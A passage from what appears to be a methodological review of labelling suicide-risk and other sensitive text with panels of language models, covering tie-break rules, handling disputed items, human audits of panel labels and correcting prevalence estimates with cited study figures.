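Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, worked out when changing one model's vote can change a panel's decision. In a panel with an odd number of models, it can do so only if the margin is a single vote. With seven models, one changed vote can reverse a 4–3 decision but not a 5–2 one, whichever way the panel decided.

With an even number of models, a tie rule makes one kind of error easier to cause than the other. Suppose six models vote and ties count as flags, so that three flags are enough to label a post unsafe. A post with two flags is labelled harmless, but one more flag would tie the vote and change the label to unsafe. A post with four flags is labelled unsafe, and it keeps that label if one model withdraws its flag, because the vote is then tied. One model's mistake can therefore turn a 4–2 majority into a false alarm, but not into a miss.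 The cautious tie-break helps protect at-risk posts, but it also gives more influence over the final labels to a model that flags too often.

Shu's data come from computer code, which can be checked by running tests. Seven models from seven companies judged 3,241 solutions to programming problems as correct or incorrect. Shu then replaced one randomly chosen vote on each solution with the result of running about a fifth of the problem's tests. Accuracy rose by 11.2 percentage points on 4–3 votes, which made up 16% of the total. Replacing one vote could not change the outcome where the margin was wider, and those votes accounted for nearly two-thirds of the panel's errors (370 of 569). A tie rule likewise can't correct the label on a post that most of the models got wrong.

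To study even panels, Shu left out each of the seven models in turn and labelled ties "incorrect", which corresponds to the cautious tie-break if "incorrect" is the flag. Replacing one vote then had these effects:

| Votes for "correct" out of six | Label before replacement | Gain in accuracy |
|---:|---|---:|
| 2 | Incorrect | 0 |
| 3 (tie) | Incorrect | 30.1 points |
| 4 | Correct | 0.8 points |

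The zero for two votes follows from the arithmetic. The gain of 30.1 points is more informative because it shows how poor the default was. At a tie, the label changes only if the replaced vote was one of the three for "incorrect", which happens half the time, and the solution passes the tests. Correct solutions always pass, and some wrong ones do too. For accuracy to rise by 30.1 points, the share of ties that were correct must have exceeded the share that were wrong but passed by 60 percentage points. Between 60% and 80% of the tied solutions were therefore correct, so the cautious default had mislabelled most tied solutions.

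This is expected when the flagged class is the rarer one. About 80% of solutions were correct, and the figure for tied votes differed only slightly or moderately. These models also tended to reject correct code when the vote was close. Models that read posts about suicide may or may not share this tendency, but the proportion of posts showing risk will usually be much lower than the 20% of solutions that were wrong here.

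### What caution costs

Flagging ties is easiest to defend in live use with human review. In the example, a reviewer who reads the 538 tied posts finds 77 people at risk, about one in seven posts, and can dismiss the rest. That is about six false alarms for each person found, and spending a few minutes on a false alarm is surely less than a sixth as bad as missing someone at risk of suicide.

The same rule is much harder to defend at the prevalence OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT messages. Among 10,000 messages, flagging ties would add about 486 false alarms and find less than one additional person at risk. If a flag also blocks a message or sends someone to the writer's home, false alarms harm people directly. They fall mostly on people who write about suicide, abuse or their own past in ways that are ambiguous to models, including survivors and people looking for support.

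When the labels are used to measure how common at-risk posts are, the cautious rule biases the estimate upward. The panel in the example flags 9.8% of posts if ties count as at risk and 4.4% if they count as harmless, while the true rate is 5%. Random tie-breaking would give 7.1%, which is still too high because false alarms outnumber misses even without the ties.

The same problem affects training data. With the cautious rule, 51% of the posts labelled at risk are harmless, compared with 8% if ties are labelled harmless. The extra errors are concentrated in the kinds of text the models disagree about, so a filter trained on these labels may learn to flag such text with confidence, even though the panel was undecided. A user of the dataset can't tell from the label whether the vote was 2–2 or 4–0.

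The effect of a tie-breaking rule is difficult to detect afterwards, as the labels from Chang Yang and colleagues show. "Behavior" and "attempt" make up 30% of their 3,722 model-labelled examples, compared with 19% of the original data. The tie rule could have contributed to the difference, but so could the choice of a suicide forum as the source, and nobody can separate the two without a count of ties. Their classifier's macro F1 rose from 0.354 to 0.510 after they added these and other new examples. But they measured the second score by cross-validation on the enlarged dataset, so a classifier that reproduced the panel's tie-breaks would apparently have been marked correct.

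### When "conservative" means not flagging

Byun and colleagues also describe their clinicians' approach as conservative and cautious, but it works in the opposite direction from a cautious tie-break. When a post was incomplete or ambiguous, the clinicians withheld crisis labels unless there were clear indicators. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026), two annotators discussed ambiguous statements, such as telling someone to go back to a particular region, and took "a more conservative approach by labeling them as non-harmful". If a methods section says only that doubtful cases were treated conservatively, readers can't tell which label those cases received.

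The two meanings suit different purposes. Requiring clear evidence keeps a benchmark's crisis labels well founded, while flagging doubtful cases protects people in live use. Combining them unknowingly causes problems. On the CRADLE test posts, the panel had already flagged 26 posts that the clinicians considered harmless and missed only four crises. Labelling more doubtful posts as crises would mostly have lowered its score, because the gold labels do not count doubtful posts as crises.

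The clinicians' guidelines lean towards urgency once a crisis is established. If a crisis could count as either past or ongoing, "ongoing" takes precedence, and active suicidal thoughts take precedence over passive ones from the same period. This is a sensible model for panels with several risk levels. If two models label a text "passive" and two label it "active", all four have detected suicidal thoughts, so the higher level is a reasonable default because it changes only how quickly someone responds. If two label it "passive" and two label it "no crisis", the tie-break decides whether the text is flagged at all, so this kind of tie should have to meet the cost threshold.

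### Tests of tie rules on the same votes

*Diverse by Reasoning* (2026) compared different tie rules with random choice on the same six committees of language models, though the committees predicted future events instead of labelling text. The results ranged from 0.022 below random choice to 0.019 above it, and none was distinguishable from the effect of an arbitrary rule.

Three of the rules beat random choice on all six committees, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time if the committees were independent. But the committees shared questions and members, and an arbitrary rule beat random choice on all six 10% of the time. Three of the five best combinations also relied partly on reverse alphabetical order, which is very unlikely to help predict the future. The study concludes that tie-breaking is not a productive way to improve such panels. Still, the range across tie-breaking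 rules was about as large as the differences the study set out to measure between methods of choosing committee members, so an unreported tie rule could have changed which method seemed best.

That result is weak evidence about a cautious rule for rare risks. The study scored predictions, where one wrong answer is presumably as bad as another, whereas a cautious tie-break is meant to reduce misses by accepting more false alarms. Such a rule can halve the number of misses without changing overall accuracy.

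Han and Takahashi counted the same safety votes in several ways. Under one alternative to the majority, a reply to a harmful request counted as a refusal, and therefore safe, if a single judge labelled it a refusal. This raised the measured safety gain from 8.5 to 26.6 points for the smallest Llama models and from 3.5 to 23.4 for the smallest Qwen models, but the gain shrank for the two larger groups of models. Changing the threshold in this way affects every two-to-one split, not just ties, and without human labels it is unclear which count was closest to the truth. Still, the results show that a rule for resolving disagreement can have a larger effect than the method being tested.

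No published experiment seems to have compared tie rules on sensitive text with gold labels. Running one would take little extra work, because the votes already exist and only the tied posts need human labels. A team could draw 200 of its tied posts at random and have clinicians label them. If 28 were at risk, the true share would probably lie between 10% and 20%. Flagging ties would be the better rule if a miss is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm, assuming a share of 10%, or more than four times as bad, assuming 20%. The estimate does not require knowing any model's error rates or assuming that the models' errors are independent.

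## Should disputed items be kept, dropped or sent to a person?

Ties are the extreme case of disagreement between models, which is more common. Three models choosing between two labels never tie, but in the example of 10,000 posts they disagree on 2,805. A team can keep the majority label for these disputed items, drop them, ask a person or another model to decide, or record the disagreement as a label.

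Keeping the majority label takes no extra work, and in the example it is right on 89% of the disputed posts. But its accuracy drops from 98% when one model flags a post to 43% when two do.

### Training on majority or unanimous labels

Byun and colleagues compared keeping disputed items with dropping them. In their training data, GPT-5, Claude and Gemini returned the same set of labels for 3,058 posts, and two of the three agreed on another 1,123. The researchers fine-tuned three open models on the unanimous posts and, separately, on all 4,181 posts with a majority, then tested each version on the 600 posts that clinicians had labelled.

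| Model | Measure | Before fine-tuning | Majority labels | Unanimous labels |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-14B | Exact match | 71.7% | 73.3% | 75.0% |
| | Macro F1 | 63.0% | 66.3% | 64.8% |
| | Macro recall | 60.5% | 62.4% | 60.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Exact match | 72.8% | 77.8% | 77.5% |
| | Macro F1 | 67.0% | 69.6% | 67.7% |
| | Macro recall | 74.0% | 70.6% | 69.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Exact match | 70.0% | 75.7% | 75.7% |
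| | Macro F1 | 67.9% | 70.4% | 70.0% |
| | Macro recall | 74.0% | 70.5% | 69.7% |

The smallest model, Qwen3-14B, did better with unanimous labels on four of the study's six measures, including exact match. Llama did slightly better with majority labels on all six. Byun and colleagues suggest that small models gain more from cleaner labels and large ones from more data, but they call this a preliminary observation. The differences in exact match are only ten posts for Qwen3-14B and two for Llama. The training sets also differ in both size and agreement, so a fairer comparison would add a third set of 3,058 posts drawn at random from the larger one.

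The macro scores, which give rare labels the same weight as common ones, are more consistent. All three models had higher macro F1 and macro recall with majority labels, which suggests that dropping disputed posts makes rare crises harder to learn.

However, macro recall fell in the two larger models with either training set, so filtering was not the main reason for the drop. Byun and colleagues attribute it to more cautious labelling after fine-tuning and to the shortage of rare categories in the training data. After fine-tuning, the models matched the clinicians' full set of labels more often but had lower average sensitivity across the labels, which is a poor trade-off for a crisis filter.

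### What a filter removes

Requiring unanimity did not thin out the training data evenly:

| | Majority set | Unanimous set | Share kept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "No crisis" labels | 1,160 | 1,020 | 88% |
| Rape | 407 | 279 | 69% |
| Suicidal thoughts, passive | 614 | 417 | 68% |
| Self-harm | 917 | 615 | 67% |
| Domestic violence | 500 | 318 | 64% |
| Suicidal thoughts, active | 494 | 306 | 62% |
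| Sexual harassment | 375 | 221 | 59% |
| Child abuse | 182 | 81 | 45% |
| Posts with two or more labels | 435 | 186 | 43% |

As a result, "no crisis" rose from 25% of the labels to 31%, while child abuse, already the rarest category, lost more than half its examples. Posts that described several crises were the most likely to be lost because the models had to agree on the whole set of labels, so a post could be disputed even when all three had found a crisis.

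*MUCH* (2025), a benchmark of false claims in AI-written answers, shows the same effect outside sensitive text. It includes an answer only if GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 agreed on every claim in it. This filter kept 76% of the answers but only 61% of the claims, because the discarded answers averaged 8.5 claims and the others 4.3. Agreement between human annotators rose from a kappa of 0.80 to 0.92 after filtering, so the remaining labels were clearer, but the benchmark lost many of its longest answers.

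A team can avoid part of this loss by requiring agreement only on the label it needs. To train a model that only detects crises, it could keep every post that all the models labelled as some kind of crisis, even if they assigned different types.

A filter removes more items as the agreement requirement gets stricter and the panel gets larger. Wang and colleagues used 17 models, required two-thirds of them to agree, and accepted labels for 7,148 of 11,189 group conversations (63.9%). They excluded the other 4,041 from both training and evaluation. In the rejected conversations, the leading label had 48% of the votes on average. Many were borderline cases, such as a wish to die that gradually becomes a discussion of methods, or an insult that could be sarcasm or real encouragement to suicide.

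Even among the accepted conversations, the models agreed least about the most dangerous ones. All the models that answered chose the same label for 18.2% of the conversations labelled irrelevant, but for only 3.7% of those labelled as suicide attempts. If Wang and colleagues had required unanimity, they would have kept about 800 conversations, including some 490 labelled irrelevant and 15 labelled as suicide attempts.

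### Easy items make an easy test

Dropping disputed items from a benchmark does a different kind of harm, because it removes the cases that the tested systems are most likely to get wrong. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) measured how much harder these cases are. They collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect labelled every comment as sexist or not, and they disagreed on 34% of the comments.

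GPT-5.6 Terra and two smaller fine-tuned models were wrong on 30% to 45% of the comments that people had disagreed about and 9% to 23% of those labelled unanimously, depending on the model and dialect. At the midpoints of those ranges, dropping the disputed comments would raise accuracy from about 77% to 84%, entirely because the test items had changed. Dropping comments that models disagree about could have a larger or smaller effect.

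Dropping disputed items can also hide what kind of mistake a system makes. When only one of three annotators called a comment sexist, GPT-5.6 Terra labelled it sexist more than half the time. The fine-tuned models erred most on comments that two annotators had called sexist, which they tended to miss. Keeping only the unanimous comments would remove much of this contrast, which a moderator choosing between the systems would want to know about.

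A test by Wang and colleagues shows how much selecting items can raise a score. To measure how early in a conversation models recognise risk, they ranked conversations by how many of 24 models had labelled them correctly and took the top 100 in each of six categories. When DeepSeek-R1 saw the whole conversation, it was right on 89.9% of this subset, compared with 74.8% in the main test with the same kind of prompt. For Qwen3.5-397B, the figures were 92.4% and 72.8%. They chose easy items deliberately, so that any error on a partial conversation would reflect the missing text, and they describe the accuracy as an upper bound for real use. Dropping split votes would probably raise scores by less, because selecting items that models agree on is a weaker filter than selecting items they get right.

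There is a reasonable case for dropping some disputed items. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) argues that test items need reliably correct labels, and gives the example of whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies "Ed ate a sandwich". Reasonable people disagree about this, so a model can score well on such items only by learning which answer annotators usually give. It may then outscore any individual person, who answers from their own judgement, and so appear superhuman.

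That argument applies to items with no correct answer, and a split vote between models is only weak evidence that an item has none. Models may disagree about a post because one of them missed a euphemism that any clinician would recognise. Benchmark developers can instead keep the disputed items, have people label them, and report scores on disputed and unanimous items separately. Readers can then see how much of a system's accuracy comes from easy cases.

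### Asking another model to decide

A large project may be unable to afford human labels for every disputed item. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) classified about 2.46 million AI replies by what each one did, such as complying, refusing, asking for clarification or offering safe help. They ran one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, with three differently worded sets of instructions. When all three runs agreed, as they did on 75.1% of the replies, they treated the label as final.

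The procedure accepted a two-to-one vote only if the dissenting run had reported low confidence, which settled just 266 replies. Almost all the rest, 611,710 replies, went to a further round of model judges. The judges saw the reply, the three proposed labels, the confidence behind each, and a short quotation that each run had given as evidence, but not the original request. After this round, 5,502 replies were flagged for human audit, or 0.2% of all replies.

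This greatly reduced the human workload, but there is little evidence that the final labels were good. One person labelled 105 of the replies without seeing the automated labels, and the two sets of labels matched on 72 (68.6%). They matched on 35 of the 38 replies that the person called compliance, but on only 5 of the 27 that the person called safe help. Gupta and Tanwisuth re-examined the mismatches and found that the person had made mistakes too. They do not report the match separately for adjudicated replies, so it is unclear whether adjudication improved on a simple majority.

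An adjudicator that sees the earlier labels is no longer independently prompted and may defer to a mistaken majority, as models often did to the invented reviewers in Hu and Qu's experiment. A team could test for this by showing the adjudicator the quoted evidence without the labels, or by swapping the labels on some items and counting how often the decision follows them. Using a different model from the ones that disagreed also makes sense, since another run of the same model will tend to repeat its mistakes.

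### Recording the disagreement

Some disputes should be left unresolved because the right label depends on who is using it. Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of safety filters that label content as safe, unsafe or "controversial". The third label is for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on an application's rules. Few training examples had this label, so the developers used disagreement between models to create more.

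They began with labels from a vote among several Qwen models, which reached an F1 above 0.9 on a small human-labelled set. They then split the training data in half. On each half they trained a strict model, which leans towards "unsafe", and a loose one, which leans towards "safe", by changing the mix of safe and unsafe examples. Each pair labelled the other half, and any item on which the strict and loose models disagreed became "controversial". (They describe the mixes inconsistently, first saying that extra safe examples make a model more permissive, then that the strict model receives them.) A larger model, Qwen3-32B, helped to correct remaining errors.

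The two models in each pair come from the same family and differ mainly in how readily they flag text, so their disagreement identifies items near the boundary between safe and unsafe, not items on which independent judges would differ. An item that both models misclassify still gets a confident label.

The third label, "controversial", lets each user choose a threshold later. Strict mode counts it as unsafe, and loose mode counts it as safe. For the largest filter, switching from strict to loose mode raised F1 on two sets of user prompts, from about 69% to 83% on ToxicChat and from about 69% to 81% on OpenAI's moderation set. On a third set, the original Aegis, the switch lowered F1 from 91% to 76%.

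This flexibility can also inflate a system's score in a comparison. The Qwen Team's average of 90.0% for English prompts uses whichever mode did better on each of seven benchmarks, and the best competing filter averaged 87.0%. Either mode used throughout averages about 86%, so the lead depends on choosing the mode after seeing the results, which a user with no labelled data could not do.

Graded labels preserve more detail. Bazaid and Zubiaga trained their smaller models on "soft labels", where a comment that two of three annotators called sexist had a target of two-thirds instead of "sexist". On split comments, this brought the models' predictions closer to the annotators' vote shares than training on majority labels did in seven of eight tests. On unanimous comments, it moved them further away in six of the eight. Accuracy on the majority label hardly changed. Soft labels are useful mainly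 to a team that cares about the disputed cases.

Vote shares need more care when the voters are models. One-third is a fair record of opinion when one of three people finds a comment sexist, but it is a poor estimate of the probability that a post comes from someone at risk when one of three models flags it. In the example, that probability is only 2%, so a filter trained on raw vote shares would learn to overestimate the risk. It is safer to store the number of flags with each item and convert it to a probability once some human labels are available.

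### Sending every split vote to a person

In the three-model example, a reviewer who reads every disputed post has 2,805 posts to read, or 28% of the collection. At two minutes each, that takes 94 hours. If the models' errors are correlated, as they usually are, the workload is smaller but more errors escape:

| | Independent errors | Error correlation 0.39 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Posts with a split vote | 2,805 | 1,712 |
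| At-risk posts among them | 240 | 147 |
| At-risk posts that no model flagged | 4 | 33 |
| Harmless posts that all three flagged | 10 | 259 |

The reviewer never sees the posts in the last two rows, so those errors remain. Disputes can therefore fall in number while the final labels get worse, for example when a team replaces one model with another that makes the same mistakes as the rest.

Reviewers do not have to read both the posts with two flags and those with one. With correlated errors, 601 posts have two flags, and reviewers who check them remove 508 false alarms but find no one the majority vote missed. Another 1,111 posts have one flag, and reviewers who check those find 54 more people at risk, about one in every 21 posts. A team building training data might check only the two-flag posts, while a team worried about misses would have to read the one-flag posts.

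In live traffic, the longer list soon becomes impractical. At OpenAI's estimated prevalence of 0.05%, and with independent errors, 10,000 messages would produce about 2,700 split votes. A reviewer who read them all would find, on average, 0.5 people whom the majority vote had missed.

Human reviewers also make mistakes. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* compares trained professional reviewers with labels settled by subject experts in two policy areas. Using the majority of three reviewers instead of one raised F1 by 3.4 and 2.7 points. A majority of three models came within 1.8 and 0.6 points of the single reviewer. These figures cover all items. Disputed items are presumably harder for people too, so one quick reading by a non-specialist may add little to the vote.

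It is also uncertain whether models disagree about the same texts as people do. *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026) labelled claims in hateful messages by whether they deserve fact-checking. Three people disagreed on 73 claims, and 53 of these were among the claims that a procedure led by language models passed to a human judge. The final labels from the human and model-led procedures agreed well, with a kappa of 0.80.

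Bazaid and Zubiaga had less success predicting human disagreement. They asked GPT-5.6 Terra how many of three annotators would call a comment sexist and ranked the comments by how divided its answers were. A randomly chosen comment on which the annotators disagreed ranked above one on which they agreed only 54% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simple classifier based on word frequencies did about as well. These predictions came from one model, and disagreement between different models might predict human disagreement better.

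*Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) proposes using the models' explanations as well as their labels. Its method prompts one model in five ways, then sorts each comment into one of four groups according to whether the labels agree and whether the explanations are similar. Comments with matching labels but dissimilar explanations could then be sent for review, which a rule based on votes alone would not flag. But the method is meant to find comments that people dispute, and models can also give the same wrong label for the same wrong reason.

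*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of anti-immigrant comments on TikTok, includes a small check of votes by people rather than models. An expert relabelled 120 comments without seeing the crowd workers' labels, and agreed with the crowd on 78 of the 81 unanimous comments but only 28 of the 39 split ones. Reviewing just the split comments, a third of the sample, would have found 11 of the 14 disagreements. The other three were on unanimous comments, so finding them would have required checking those too.

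## How can a panel's labels be checked against human judgement?

A team that sends only disputed items to reviewers never tests the labels its models agree on. To learn how often those labels are wrong, it has to compare a sample drawn from all the panel's labels with human labels. It also has to decide whose judgement counts when people disagree.

### Consistent labels and correct labels

A labelling method is *reliable* if it gives the same label when the team repeats the run or substitutes another model. It is *valid* if the label is right. Agreement between models measures reliability. Low agreement also casts doubt on validity, since two models that give different labels can't both be right. But models that agree may all be wrong, as Kohli's nine models sometimes were, and the team can find such errors only by checking the labels against a standard from outside the panel.

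Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models as judges of AI replies. Two judges that companies use in production had a test–retest reliability above 0.95 but also a severe position bias, so the order of the replies influenced their verdicts. Repeating the runs alone would not have revealed this bias.

A second automated system is not an independent standard for checking a panel's labels either. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) used two automated graders but checked only one against a person. It treats agreement between the two as corroborating evidence rather than human validation.

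### The alternative annotator test

The obvious check is to count how often the panel matches the majority label of several people. But individual people don't always match that majority, so it's hard to know whether 80%, say, is a good score. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, solve this by comparing the model with each person in turn:

1. At least three people and the model label a random sample of items.
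2. The researcher leaves out one person. For each item, the model's score is the share of the remaining people who chose the same label as the model. The left-out person gets a score in the same way.
3. The researcher counts how often the model scored at least as well as the person, and how often the person scored at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
4. A statistical test checks whether the model's share of items is significantly greater than the person's share minus an allowance. The allowance reflects the higher cost of human labels. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
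5. The researcher repeats this for every person and corrects for having run several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Suppose two clinicians label a post as a crisis, a third doesn't, and the model agrees with the first two. When the third clinician is left out, the model scores 1 and that clinician scores 0. When either of the other two is left out, the model and that clinician tie at one-half.

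The result can depend on the allowance. Suppose that over 100 posts the model scores higher than one clinician on 8, lower on 12 and the same on 80. The model's share is then 88% and the clinician's is 92%. With an allowance of 0.2, the model wins (P < 0.001), although the clinician did slightly better. With an allowance of 0.1, it doesn't win (P = 0.09). The test is therefore most lenient when the annotators are experts, as they usually are for text about suicide. Calderon and colleagues suggest requiring more than half the wins where the stakes are high.

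The researchers tried six models and four ways of prompting on ten datasets, and on nine, at least one model passed with some form of prompting. The dataset closest to sensitive text contains experts' ratings of the emotional support that language models offered queer young people. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each won against three of the four experts. But when they tested the ten rated qualities separately, every model failed on four of them, often ones that call for emotional intelligence or an understanding of context.

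### Testing a vote, and testing rare labels

The test needs only one label per item, so a panel's majority label can replace a single model's. Calderon and colleagues tried this on five datasets, with votes that combined several models and prompts. The vote of all the models beat each individual model on only one task, which was about associations between words. On the task about support for queer young people, the vote had an 80% chance of doing at least as well as a randomly chosen expert, compared with 83% for Gemini 1.5 Flash when its prompt included four worked examples.

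The basic test is a poor check on rare labels. Suppose that 5 of 100 posts are at risk and that three clinicians agree on every post. A program that never flags a post ties with each clinician on 95 posts and loses on five. Its share is 95% against each clinician's 100%, so it passes against all three even with the smallest allowance. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified version for imbalanced labels, and a team that labels text about suicide should not use the test without a change of this kind.

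### When different people label different items

The test compares a model with individual annotators, so each annotator must label many of the same items. Large projects often spread the work over many annotators instead. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test to this case by ignoring who gave which label, but the adapted version still needs at least three human labels per item.

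A program runs several hundred bootstrap rounds. In each round, it picks three human labels for each sampled item and calculates Krippendorff's alpha, then replaces one of them with the model's label and recalculates alpha. The model passes if disagreement (1 minus alpha) grows by less than 10% in at least 95% of the rounds. For example, if the human labels have an alpha of 0.70, alpha with the model's labels must stay above 0.67.

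Alpha corrects for chance, so this version detects the program that never flags anything. In the example with five at-risk posts, replacing one clinician with the program would lower alpha from 1 to about 0.48.

In simulations with 100 items, the test accepted 88% of the models that were more accurate than the simulated people and under 5% of the less accurate ones. Tasks with only two labels needed more items. Omar and colleagues then tested 18 models on 20 real datasets of text, images, sound and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations with step-by-step prompting, and in 95 with the best prompt for each model. No model passed on a well-known hate-speech dataset.

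One dataset of photographs also had established correct labels, so the researchers could check the test itself. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. But the test cannot detect errors that models share with people. It also means little when people hardly agree, because a model that answers at random can pass when human alpha is below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend an alpha of at least 0.2 before running it.

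Many projects can afford only one human label for most items. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users disagree with them, had one expert label 320 replies and a second expert label 100 of those without seeing the first expert's labels. On a question with four possible answers, kappa was 0.52 between the model judge and the expert and 0.54 between the two experts, so the judge looked about as good as another expert. But on replies where both experts agreed, the judge gave their answer only 44.9% of the time. The judge therefore also made errors on replies that the experts did not find ambiguous, which single labels would not have revealed. When the four answers were merged into two, the judge matched the experts' shared answer 85.2% of the time.

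Agreement between people and agreement between the model and people should also be measured on the same items. In *Auto-Features* (2026), a study of car adverts, kappa was 0.682 between the model and people and 0.641 between people. The model's figure comes from 1,301 tasks, but only 108 of those had labels from two people. If those 108 were harder than average, the comparison makes the model look better than it should. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) avoids this problem by holding out each person in turn on the same items the model judged. It also warns against selecting only items on which people disagree, since human agreement on them will be low by construction and almost any judge may look good in comparison.

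### An audit of the 10,000 posts

These tests check whether a model or panel can stand in for a person. Estimating how many at-risk posts the panel has missed requires a separate audit of its labels.

In the running example, the majority rule flags 714 posts and labels the other 9,286 harmless. False alarms are easy to measure, because clinicians who read 200 of the flagged posts can estimate the precision, which is 63% here, to within about seven percentage points. Misses are much harder to measure, because only 52 of the posts labelled harmless (0.56%) are misses. A random sample of 300 of those posts would contain 1.7 misses on average, and nearly one sample in five would contain none.

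An audit that finds no misses still leaves room for many. The "rule of three" gives the upper limit. If a share p of the posts are misses, the chance of finding none among n posts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ n

If clinicians read 300 posts labelled harmless and find no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate is 1%, or 93 missed posts, and the panel's sensitivity could be as low as 83%. To show that the miss rate is below one in 1,000, they would have to read 3,000 of these posts without finding a miss.

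Sampling by vote pattern makes better use of the clinicians' time. *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling* (Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues, 2026) proposes stratified sampling, which draws separately from each group of items, for checking models' judgements of search results. In the example, 2,357 of the posts labelled harmless received one flag and 6,929 received none. The one-flag group contains 48 of the 52 misses. If clinicians read 150 posts from each group, each post they read represents about 16 posts in the one-flag group and about 46 in the no-flag group, and the estimate has to weight them accordingly.

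How much this helps depends on whether the models' errors are correlated. The table gives the standard error, or typical sampling error, of the estimated number of misses:

| Posts read | Independent errors (52 misses) | Error correlation 0.39 (87 misses) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 300 at random | 40 | 50 |
| 200 with one flag, 100 with none | 29 | 53 |
| 150 with one flag, 150 with none | 30 | 45 |
| 100 with one flag, 200 with none | 35 | 43 |

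Concentrating clinicians' review on posts with one flag works best if errors are independent, but it does worse than a random sample if errors are correlated, because more of the at-risk posts then have no flags. A team won't know which case applies before the audit, but the equal split is close to the best choice in both. Even so, with correlated errors, the 95% interval for its estimate would run from almost zero to about 175 misses, and halving that width would take four times as many posts.

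*Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of language models for finance, chose answers for human labelling according to whether two judge models agreed. The judges disagreed on 252 of 3,000 answers. A person labelled all 252 and an equal number on which the judges agreed, and the researchers then weighted the two groups by their frequency. The main judge, DeepSeek, matched the person on an estimated 91.4% of all answers and about 60% of the disputed ones. These figures imply that both judges were wrong on about 5% of all answers, which is more than half of DeepSeek's errors.

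Auditors' errors matter most where true cases are rare. If a clinician wrongly marks 1% of harmless posts as at risk, a random sample of 300 will produce on average about three false "misses", more than the 1.7 real ones. A second clinician should therefore read every apparent miss. Posts on which the panel's models disagree also need extra readers. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), experts agreed with each other 93% of the time on texts where models mostly agreed, but only 60% of the time where models disagreed.

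People who check the labels should not see the panel's votes. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), two people checked 185 replies to harmful requests without seeing the automatic labels or which model had written each reply. They agreed on 182 of the 183 replies that both labelled safe or unsafe. Compared with the final human labels, one automatic judge wrongly labelled six safe replies unsafe and the other seven, and each missed one unsafe reply.

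### Correcting an estimate of prevalence

The panel flags 7.14% of the posts, although only 5% are at risk. If a team knows the panel's sensitivity s and false-alarm rate f, it can correct the estimate. The share of flagged posts is π × s + (1 − π) × f, where π is the prevalence, and solving for π gives

prevalence = (share flagged − f) ÷ (s − f)

For the majority rule, the corrected share is (0.0714 − 0.028) ÷ (0.896 − 0.028) = 0.05, which matches the true share. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the uncorrected share is too high when the true share is low and too low when it is high. For this panel, the change happens at a true share of about 21%, so the uncorrected share would overstate almost any realistic rate of suicide risk.

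The accuracy of the correction depends on the accuracy of the two rates. If the team measured f on 300 harmless posts, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.9% to 4.7%, which would put the corrected prevalence between about 3% and 7%. The method breaks down at a prevalence as low as the 0.05% that OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT messages, because an error of 0.1 percentage points in f would either more than triple the estimate or make it negative. The rates also have to be measured on material similar to what the panel is labelling, because a panel that rarely flags harmless posts in a forum about cars may often do so in one about depression.

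Another method estimates the correction from an audit of the same collection. It subtracts the estimated number of false alarms from the panel's 714 flags and adds the estimated number of misses. With the true numbers, that is 714 − 266 + 52 = 500. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends this kind of correction, called prediction-powered inference, however well the judge agrees with people. The panel here needs it even though 96.8% of its labels are right, because it overstates the prevalence by 43%. The guide also recommends choosing the items for human labelling at random and adjusting the judge's instructions on other data, since a judge tuned on the audit items would perform better on them than elsewhere.

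### One model chosen on 206 messages

Human labels can also help a team decide whether to use a vote at all. In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2026) studied how chatbots respond to people in a mental health crisis. They needed to sort 2,046 user messages into "no crisis" or six kinds of crisis, such as suicidal ideation, self-harm and violent thoughts.

Four experts and three models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-nano and Llama 4 Scout) first labelled a separate set of 206 messages using the same instructions. GPT-4o-mini had the highest agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, so the researchers had it label the other 2,046 messages alone.

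The three models had already labelled the 206 messages, so scoring their majority vote would have needed no further labelling, and it would have shown whether voting was worth running three models instead of one. The sample is also small for seven labels, with an average of about 29 messages per label, so the best of the three models may have come first partly by chance. The researchers chose both sets to cover every category, so agreement on them can't be used to estimate how many false alarms the model would raise in ordinary traffic.

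An error in these labels can affect the study's later results. Another model, acting as judge, rated the chatbots' replies from harmful to fully appropriate, and its instructions included the crisis category GPT-4o-mini had assigned. If that category was wrong, the judge may have rated the reply against the wrong standard.

### 112 people and 350 conversations

The human labels have served as the standard so far, but people often disagree about what is unsafe. The DICES-350 dataset can be used to measure this disagreement because 112 people rated every one of its 350 chatbot conversations on sensitive topics. They answered questions about harm, bias, misinformation and politics, and a person's rating counted as unsafe if they chose any of the problems.

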